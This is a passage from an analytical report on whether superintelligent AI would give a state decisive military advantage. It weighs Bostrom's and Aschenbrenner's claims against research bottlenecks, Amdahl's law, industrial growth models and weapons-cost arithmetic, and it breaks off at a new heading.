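# Whether superintelligence will decide military power, and for how long

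## What is claimed, and what "decisive" would mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including weapons design and war planning. Many people in AI companies and in government believe that the first state to build it will gain a military advantage no rival can counter, and some of them base policy on that belief. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI, as Mateusz recounts in a critique for the research group Convergence Analysis. Sceptics reply that someone must still test, build and field the weapons, that rivals adapt, and that a country with nuclear weapons can respond to defeat with a catastrophic nuclear strike.

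Writers disagree partly about the facts, but much of the dispute is over the word "decisive", which they use to mean different things.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes each contributor's own definition, but most of them describe a system that performs tasks that matter, at or above human level, across a general range, and with some autonomy. Superintelligence is the step beyond AGI. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the contributors, thinks that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more a placeholder than a definition, since nobody can describe in advance what such a system would do.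 He suggests asking what it could not do, or would struggle to do, which is also the more useful question for military purposes.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI lead is how far, in months or years, one state's best AI is ahead of a rival's. How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead may be hardly noticeable when progress is slow, but when progress is very fast, it may make the leader's AI different in kind from the rival's.

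Since September 2026, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence", in two words, for all AI, whatever its ability. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Cameron Stanley, speaking for the office, refers to "decisive military superiority across every domain". According to the announcement, existing programs continue uninterrupted under the new name. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that others have urged the office to publish more about itself, as its predecessor did.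 A US official who speaks of giving "super intelligence" to the troops may mean ordinary software, so official uses of the term are not evidence about capability either way.

### How the claim developed

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea from Good through the science fiction author Vernor Vinge and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the claim its name, "decisive strategic advantage", by which he means a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for "complete world domination".

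For Bostrom's early readers, whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage depended mostly on how fast AI improved. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, the first project to do so would leave everyone else decades behind. If that took months or years, several projects would be advancing at once and none need be far ahead. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter. In that discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would confer a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change were slower.

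One of the group's estimates was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano observed that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. These figures are evidence against a small company conquering the world from its data centre. They are much weaker evidence against conquest by the United States or China, which would start with large armed forces and a large share of the world economy and so need a far smaller rise in productivity.

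In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, turned the philosophers' concept into a forecast about those two states. *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. Applied to weapons, they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would automate factory labour too, so the leader would also out-produce its rival in drones and missile interceptors. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. If AI improves quickly enough, a lead of "mere months" might be decisive, perhaps through hacking alone. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably even be enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent before the enemy could use it.

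The low end of Aschenbrenner's one-to-three-year figure fits poorly with the other numbers. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, and Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. An AI lead of two or three years would therefore reproduce the coalition's lead, but a lead of one year would yield only about ten years, unless research ran much faster than the stated rate. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow progress, but does not appear to adjust the one-to-three-year figure for them.

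Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a milder claim in the same year. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes at length, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy. This assumes that the coalition can secure its own supply chain and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Even a temporary lead would be enough, because the aim is to convince rivals that they do better by joining the coalition than by fighting a stronger opponent. Mateusz treats this as equivalent to Bostrom's concept, which seems hasty, because a state can be strong enough to make its rivals prefer a deal and still be far from able to dominate them.

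By June 2026 the language was stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI is likely to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Taken literally, the comparison implies more than four centuries of military change in three years, over ten times Aschenbrenner's rate. Amodei surely means it as an image, and he offers no calculation that would make it an estimate.

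Two 2025 publications treat the claim as more conditional. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, as pimpale summarises it, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a decisive advantage is possible in theory, but expect rivals who believe in it to sabotage the leading project first. Their argument holds only if those rivals notice the project's progress in time and have the means to sabotage it. At RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five national security problems that AGI might pose, starting with the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He gave the example of an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack.

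Mitre says only that AGI *might* do this, and the example removes only cyber retaliation. The stated consequence is disruption of the military balance "in key theaters", which is serious but falls short of world domination.

### Three strengths of advantage

Sorting these claims by what the leader could actually do, and to whom, gives three levels.

The weakest version of the claim is that superintelligence would give a state an edge over weaker states. The United States has long had such an edge, and its record shows that military superiority does not guarantee that a state gets its way. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the stronger side by every measure but still failed to secure the governments it wanted. Hardly anyone disputes that superintelligence might widen this edge enormously, but this version of the claim matters least to the balance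 between great powers.

Conventional dominance comes next. It is the ability to defeat another great power's non-nuclear forces with few losses. No state has that over the United States or China today. Gaining it would be a historic change and could settle a naval war or the fate of a disputed island, but only if the losing side accepted defeat rather than escalating. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, illustrates the importance of this condition with North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. With them, North Korea is quite secure against invasion, and the vast American superiority in soldiers, tanks and warheads has not noticeably helped Washington stop its weapons program. Fearon concludes that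 even massive AI-driven growth would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary in the classical sense of taking territory.

The highest level is a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, which requires neutralising retaliation. According to Pimpale, a nuclear deterrent works only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to order a second strike, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the strike would do harm that the attacker cares about. The attacker has to break at least one of those conditions.

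pimpale also tightens Bostrom's definition in a way worth keeping. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Will belongs in the definition because a capability that its owner would never use is of little help. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might serve a terrorist group's purposes; for a democracy it is not an option at all. So the same technology can be decisive in one pair of hands and useless in another.

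Evidence for one level does not establish the next. Iraq in 1991 was a weaker state without nuclear weapons, so the coalition's victory supports the first claim directly, the second by analogy and the third hardly at all. Aschenbrenner needs separate arguments for the nuclear case, and he offers some: better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and enormous numbers of interceptors.

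### One weapon, or something like electricity

The claim that superintelligence will define future military power can mean that it will produce a particular device or technique that wins wars, or that everything armed forces do will depend on it, as radar, arms factories and command posts depend on electricity. Aschenbrenner relies on both ideas. Mitre's wonder weapon is an example of the first. Amodei has the second in mind when he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence work.

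The difference affects how much being first is worth. A single weapon can work within a short lead, particularly if it is secret. pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret. A state can coerce a rival by threatening to use the first kind, but it has to use the second kind to gain anything, which makes the second kind more dangerous and harder to use for long-term control over a rival.

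If superintelligence is a general input to military power, the advantage goes to whoever absorbs it best. Mitre lists this possibility separately, as a "systemic shift", and suggests it might change the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and centralised and decentralised command. Mitre reads the history of military innovation as suggesting that adopting a new technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. If so, a state could develop superintelligence first and still lose the military benefit to a rival that reorganised its forces sooner.

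### Where AI stands in December 2026

Amodei writes that four years ago AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies and have made similar gains in mathematics, physics and biology. Amodei also holds that the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, have proved that AI is now a tool of national strategic consequence. None of this is yet superintelligence, but people now talk about it arriving within years, and some within months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

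Forecasts of this kind come partly from people who sell the product, but the recent record suggests discounting them only lightly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei said in June 2026 that if scaling continued for another year or two, it would probably yield a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Multiplying that by the same factor of one to three gives a range from mid-2027 to mid-2032. This is a rough extension of a rule for much shorter forecasts, but it is reason enough to take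 the military question seriously now.

### From an AI lead to a political result

Suppose a superintelligent system designs a drone swarm far better than anything in service. Engineers have to test the design, and factories have to mass-produce it. Then armed forces have to buy it, train with it and change how they fight. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, counts "a thousand tiny policy decisions" in the production stage and thousands more in making the result an operational capability. The swarm meets an enemy only after all these steps, and the enemy will have been adapting in the meantime. Cyber operations can be faster because software doesn't have to be manufactured. By either route, a leader that wants to subdue a nuclear power must still deal with its retaliation. Finally, there has to be a political result, in which the rival gives something up or loses the means to refuse.

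Time runs through all of this. Call the AI lead $L$, the leader's fielding delay (the time between a capability existing and armed forces using it in operations) $F_l$, and the rival's fielding delay $F_r$. If the rival develops the same capability on its own, the leader has it in service alone for

$$W = L + F_r - F_l.$$

With a lead of 12 months, if both sides take 36 months to field the capability, the leader waits three years and then has one year of advantage. If the rival can field it in 24 months, the leader has no advantage. The formula gives the length of the window but not the size of the gap inside it, which depends on how fast research is moving. A rival can also shorten $L$ during those three years by stealing or sabotaging the leader's AI.

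## How far AI could speed up weapons research

The argument for a very large speed-up begins with the supply of researchers. Raising and training a physicist takes more than twenty years, but the owner of an AI system that does a physicist's work can run as many copies as it has computer chips for. The research workforce could therefore grow as fast as data centres do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this point about research in general, arguing that adding computing power is faster, cheaper and more flexible than training people. Situational Awareness applies it to weapons. Aschenbrenner illustrates the promised century of progress by imagining the twentieth century sped up, with armies going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

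Adding researchers does not speed up progress proportionally, because fields get harder as they mature. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Still, going from thousands of weapons scientists to millions or billions is a far bigger increase than 18-fold, and would probably have a substantial effect. A more serious difficulty is that weapons scientists spend much of their time waiting for things that extra scientists cannot supply, such as a slot on a test range.

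### OpenAI's submarine example

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, ask what AI companies would have to find out before governments could plan for such changes. They interviewed senior figures in national security and some economists. The 18 people they thank by name include the heads of RAND and of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and a former Secretary of the Navy. None of the interviewees felt confident predicting what AI would do. The paper makes no forecast either, but it lists technical unknowns, the first of which is when and how AI will speed up science that matters militarily.

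A table in the paper gives four examples of advances that could upset deterrence:

- coatings that absorb radar and infrared, making ships and aircraft harder to detect
- quantum and magnetic sensors that could find submarines
- mathematical breakthroughs against encryption, including the newer kinds meant to resist quantum computers
- denser batteries, for drones that can stay out longer

Researchers are already working on all four, and Pruet and colleagues expect at least some progress within a few decades. They add that some of the most disruptive past advances, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, came as a surprise, so the real list is probably longer.

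In their main example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would be where planners would otherwise have expected it around 2130. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and whose safety depends on being hard to find. Before the last one first deploys, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that boat retires.

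The tenfold rate is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues do not say how likely it is. They say that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Others have suggested similar rates. Aschenbrenner's figure, a century of progress in under a decade, is slightly more than tenfold, and the paper also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Whether a weapons programme could go ten times faster depends on what it spends its time on.

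### From theory to certification

A new weapon goes through roughly six stages: theory, design, simulation, prototype, live test and certification. The order is approximate, because engineers often have to go back a stage or run two at once.

Theory is thinking and calculation, so AI could speed it up almost without limit. It could speed up design nearly as much. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon has been moving from paper-based to model-based design. Once a weapon exists as a computer model, AI can alter it thousands of times before anyone builds a physical version.

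Simulation also happens on computers, and AI can write the code, choose the cases and interpret the results. But a simulation depends on measurements of the real world, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out from experience at Los Alamos in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. Engineers may have decades of test data for a missile much like existing ones, but they have little for a material or speed that nobody has tried, so the simulation may be wrong in ways that no amount of thinking will reveal.

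Once weapons research reaches the prototype stage, physical work determines its speed. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two of them. Proposing a million compositions would not create more instrument time, though it might produce better candidates for those two slots.

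A live missile test may last minutes, but someone must first build the missile, prepare the instruments and book the range. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its nuclear weapons designers have relied on simulation more than almost anyone, but they still use flight test vehicles. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) discusses a new one.

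Certification is slow for a different reason. AI can draft and check the documents, but DeBardeleben argues that a person or institution with authority must still accept the remaining risk. A government can shorten this stage more easily than any other, by accepting more risk. In a war, or in a race that felt like one, it might skip much of the process.

DeBardeleben considers the obvious reply that choosing and interpreting tests is itself reasoning, so capable AI should make testing cheaper too. This is partly right, because AI can reduce the number of measurements engineers need, but it cannot use a measurement that nobody has made. For example, a designer who needs three test flights instead of thirty saves years, even if each flight takes as long as before.

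### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, called Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. Let $s$ be the share of a programme's time that AI can accelerate, and $k$ the factor by which AI accelerates it. If the whole programme used to take one unit of time, the part that AI cannot help with still takes $1-s$, and the rest now takes $s/k$. So

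$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

If AI can accelerate 70% of the work in a 12-year programme, or 8.4 years, the other 3.6 years of work still take as long as before. Doing the accelerated part ten times faster would cut it to ten months and the whole programme to 4.4 years. Doing it instantly would save only another ten months.

| Share AI can accelerate ($s$) | Length of a 12-year programme at $k = 10$ | Length at unlimited $k$ | Maximum speed-up |
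|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 6.0 years | 2 times |
| 70% | 4.4 years | 3.6 years | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 10 times |
| 95% | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 20 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires $s$ to be above 90%, because at exactly 90% AI would have to be infinitely fast. If $s$ is 95%, a $k$ of 19 is enough.

The 70% is only an assumption for the arithmetic. Duraisamy's figures of 90% for pure mathematics and 30% for commercial aviation are also illustrative guesses. The aviation figure is probably too low for weapons research, because Duraisamy counts retraining pilots and replacing whole fleets, which come after development.

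*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also arrives at 90%, but by nearly opposite reasoning. It uses the formula to explain Amodei's estimate that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. The paper treats 90% of scientific labour as routine work that AI can accelerate, including running experiments, and 10% as insight, which has to come one step at a time. That limits the speed-up to tenfold, which would compress a century into ten years. Compressing it into five would require AI to accelerate 95% of the labour. Duraisamy instead assumes that AI can accelerate insight and that experiments are the obstacle. Superintelligence would by definition be good at insight, so Duraisamy's version seems the better guide to how far it could speed up weapons research.

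The formula treats $s$ as fixed, but it could change, since better designs need fewer prototypes and robots can do some of the laboratory work. The formula also describes a single programme, while Aschenbrenner's claim is about a century of them. If each generation of weapons takes 12 years and depends on lessons from the last, a century holds about eight generations. At 3.6 years each, they would take 30 years, which is extremely fast by historical standards but still three times too slow for the claim.

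A superintelligence might do better by skipping generations of weapons, designing the fourth without anyone having built the first three. It is hard to say how often that would work. Engineers could in principle work out some of the lessons of a failed aircraft before building it. But nobody in 1916 could have built a stealth bomber, even from perfect drawings, because the materials, engines and computers it needed did not exist.

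### Where research has already sped up

The strongest evidence that AI could greatly speed up research comes from mathematics. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It used up to 10,000 agents to produce the proof, which DeBardeleben treats as only a claim for now.

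There has also been progress on smaller problems, such as the degree-diameter problem, where the goal is to find the largest network in which no point has too many links and no two points are too far apart. A public table tracks the best networks for 126 versions of the problem. By 7 October it had logged 192 new records for 2026, across 80 of those versions. DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and does not prove that AI caused the rise.

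*Q* (2026), a note by METR, which evaluates AI models, compares several kinds of discovery up to August. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 reported by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, though this was harder to measure, and the September and October results were still to come.

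METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which includes work on chess engines, industrial planning software and faster ways to multiply large matrices. This is surprising, since computers can check such improvements with little computation. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or that people have spent less on these problems. Either way, ease of checking alone does not seem to guarantee that progress will speed up.

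AI research falls in between, because it needs experiments but can run them on computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers judged themselves about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, but adds that this estimate is probably too high. Even a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not make the whole field move four times as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

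There is much less evidence from physical science. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) describes an encouraging case at a Duke University laboratory that grows semiconductors a few atoms thick. Finding the right furnace settings normally takes months of trial and error. The laboratory gave an AI system the published literature and the limits of the laboratory's equipment, and the material grew on the first attempt with the settings the system chose. This is the same kind of reduction in physical testing as needing three flights instead of thirty, but it is one success, reported by the head of the laboratory.

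Robots can also run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer treatment (Sisson 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). So far they handle a limited range of experiments. Stanford data scientist James Zou said that most of what laboratories can automate is chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

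A 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, seemed to provide a proper measurement, reporting large gains from AI in an industrial materials laboratory. This report leaves it out because MIT later said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### Where the gains get lost

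Hall describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Respondents came from online panels, so the sample may include too many heavy users of AI.

Respondents in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) estimated that AI saved them about seven hours a week, which is a speed-up of about 1.2 times on a 40-hour week. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which lowers their speed-up to 1.15 times or less.

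Software provides the best measurements that do not rely on people's own estimates. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers using the full range of tools, including autonomous agents, saved sets of code changes 180% more often. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

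Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with fresh human effort. They estimate that the two substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25 (at zero, they would not substitute at all). In their model, this means that even unlimited code produces a limited gain. If $\theta$ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets 1% more code, the most that the stage can gain is a factor of

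$$(1-\theta)^{-1/3}.$$

With $\theta$ at 0.9, the limit is about 2.2. Amdahl's law gives 10 for a share of 90%, because it assumes people can move the time they save on coding to the remaining work. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed, which they admit is a simplification for programmers. That assumption may be more accurate for weapons, since engineers freed from design work cannot do the work of a test range.

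Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields, and AI's effect on weapons research could be larger or smaller. The bottleneck in their data is human review, and a superintelligence that reliably reviewed its own code would remove most of it. A weapons programme has the same bottleneck, but it also has physical ones that would remain.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical on more general grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and from adopting them, and expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what AI can do. Their argument applies mostly to armed forces adopting a finished technology.

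In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) point to a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers grows faster than the number of breakthroughs. They think AI could make this worse, for example by improving the predictions of a wrong theory, so that researchers keep it for longer.

The 2026 results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. Weapons programmes also face less pressure to publish than universities do, because they are judged by whether their weapons work. Wrong theories are a greater concern where tests are rare, as they are for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

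### From proofs to weapons

AI has sped up mathematics first because checking answers there takes almost no effort. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI can generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions in mathematics, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Most weapons hardware is closer to biomedicine, since checking a model's output in a physical field means doing the experiment, as Gamble puts it.

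AI speedups carry over best to the parts of weapons research that are themselves mathematics or software, and the four advances in OpenAI's table differ a lot in how much of that work they involve. Breaking encryption is nearly all mathematics, while coatings and batteries are mostly materials work, in which someone has to make each candidate, measure it and test how long it lasts.

In undersea sensing, a tenfold speed-up in research is believable for detection algorithms but doubtful for new sensors. Algorithms that pick a submarine's faint magnetic trace out of the noise could improve very quickly if a navy has recordings to test them on. New superconducting sensors might help more, but engineers would have to make them, cool them and take them to sea. Pruet and colleagues say that AI is showing promise in the search for better superconductors, with no confirmed breakthrough as of February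 2026.

The state with the best records of past tests has an advantage. DeBardeleben expects these records to become more valuable as simulation expands, because they show where researchers can trust the models. He also notes that the American nuclear laboratories hold classified data that nobody can assemble elsewhere. A newcomer with equally good AI but no such records would have to run many of the tests itself.

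The value of $s$ also depends on the type of weapon. A team can build a small drone and fly it the same day, so $s$ may be well above 90% for drone software and for many changes to the drone itself. For a submarine or a large missile, an $s$ of 70% to 80% seems a reasonable guess, which would limit the speed-up to between three and five times. That would cut a 12-year programme to roughly two and a half to four years.

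More automation could raise those limits. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will accelerate at different rates, depending on how well they remove their validation bottlenecks, and describes laboratories where AI can order experiments as a service. A government could do the same for weapons, with robotic workshops and many more test ranges, but it would first have to build them, starting at the pace that was possible before automation.

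## Turning designs into weapons in quantity

In 2025 two American companies took a cruise missile from concept to flight test in 16 weeks, using AI-driven design and manufacturing. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two other former officials give this example in The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*. They conclude that a nation able to "surge weapons production in weeks" has a decisive advantage. Sixteen weeks is remarkably fast, but it took the companies only as far as a flight test, well short of producing missiles in quantity.

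Russia launched more than 4,700 ordinary drones and 4,000 jet-powered ones at Ukraine in October 2026, according to *Росія нарощує запаси ракет і випускає понад 200 одиниць на місяць* (2026), a news digest from the Ukrainian site h.ua. If a superintelligence gave Ukraine the design for an interceptor that never missed, but Ukrainian factories could make only 100 a month, they would stop about 1% of those drones. AI has to speed up production as well as research to decide a war between large states.

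### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that it could. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, so that an ordinary worker can do what only the best could do before. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and this stock of machines doubles about once a year. In the third, machines assemble things atom by atom, and their number doubles in days or weeks.

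Some readers think these estimates are too low. David Manheim objected that the first stage assumes workers' ability follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than average, the gain from making everyone work like them would be far larger. Another reader asked why Davidson and Hadshar treat the reproduction rates of living things as a limit on the third stage, since evolution need not have found the fastest design. That is a fair point, but nobody has built such a machine, so any number for the third stage is a guess.

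There is better evidence for the second stage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make aluminium. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must then also produce, and calculates that if the economy reinvested everything, it would double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" allowing for construction time.

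This would be far faster than normal economic growth because an economy that can manufacture its own workers has a reason to reinvest nearly everything it produces. Today a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. The robot workers would also be cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

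The economist Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the tables capture what industries need from each other, but weaker evidence about an economy with no workers, which would make mostly machinery. Binder also assumes AI that can do any remote job and can therefore operate robots well. In August 2026, Binder judged that current systems were not close to this.

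The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already runs on robots, and building that economy would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

### Overtaking a larger rival

Suppose a rival starts with $R$ times the leader's industrial output. If the leader's output doubles every $d$ years and the rival's every $D$ years, the leader catches up after

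$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/d - 1/D}$$

years. Take a rival four times as large that grows at 7% a year, which means doubling about every ten years. A leader that doubles every year would overtake it in two years and three months.

That example leaves out the transition. If the leader's whole economy instead first follows the schedule Binder gives for electricity and then doubles yearly, it overtakes the rival after six years and eight months. By then the rival may well have built its own robot factories.

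Building weapons also slows growth. Binder's fastest rate assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, but output spent on missiles does not add productive capacity. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12, and over five years it would grow eightfold instead of 32-fold. The leader would therefore do best to delay building weapons for as long as possible, but this is dangerous if its rival might attack early.

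### Would weapons become ten times cheaper?

Govind Pimpale, the blogger who tightened Bostrom's definition, thinks AI could have a large effect even without better robots. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale claims that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. Pimpale argues that aerospace is mostly desk work, citing the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is "cost of revenues", roughly the cost of making and delivering what they sell.

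With these shares, if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the companies' spending would fall only two- to threefold, not tenfold, because they would still have to pay the cost of revenues. The table shows this calculation, using figures from Rocket Lab's *Form 8-K* (2026) and Firefly Aerospace's *Form 8-K* (2026). Pimpale's range matches Rocket Lab's accounts for 2024 and Firefly's for 2025.

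| Company and year | Research | Administration | Cost of revenues | Saving if the first two were free | Cut in cost of revenues also needed for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Lab, 2024 | 27.9% | 21.0% | 51.1% | 2.0 times | 80% |
| Rocket Lab, 2025 | 32.6% | 19.9% | 47.5% | 2.1 times | 79% |
| Firefly, 2025 | 47.6% | 21.7% | 30.7% | 3.3 times | 67% |

Pimpale would reply that production costs also include a lot of desk work, such as the salaries of quality and test engineers and the supplier research included in the price of each component. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If AI also removed half the cost of revenues, the total saving would be four- to sixfold. A tenfold saving would require removing two-thirds to four-fifths of it, which AI probably couldn't do without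 robots, since welding, assembly, materials and launch operations would still cost money.

Some of the saving also depends on building very few copies. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 billion to design and $1 million a copy to build. If the government buys 100, each costs $11 million, and free design would save 91%. If it buys 10,000, each costs $1.1 million, and free design would save only 9%. As Pimpale says, star trackers are expensive because suppliers spread their research costs over a few sales. But the plans that most need cheap hardware involve enormous numbers of units. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

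AI may cut costs more for defence products than for commercial rockets. Defence products require more paperwork, and their engineers need security clearances, which makes those engineers scarce and expensive, whereas an AI would need clearing only once. Still, without better robots, a two- to sixfold saving seems more reasonable to expect than a tenfold one.

This matters for the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A tenfold saving on the interceptor would make the two costs equal. A two- to threefold saving would bring the interceptor down to $3–5 million, still three to five times the cost of the missile. Pimpale also imagines a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold saving.

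### What the factories need

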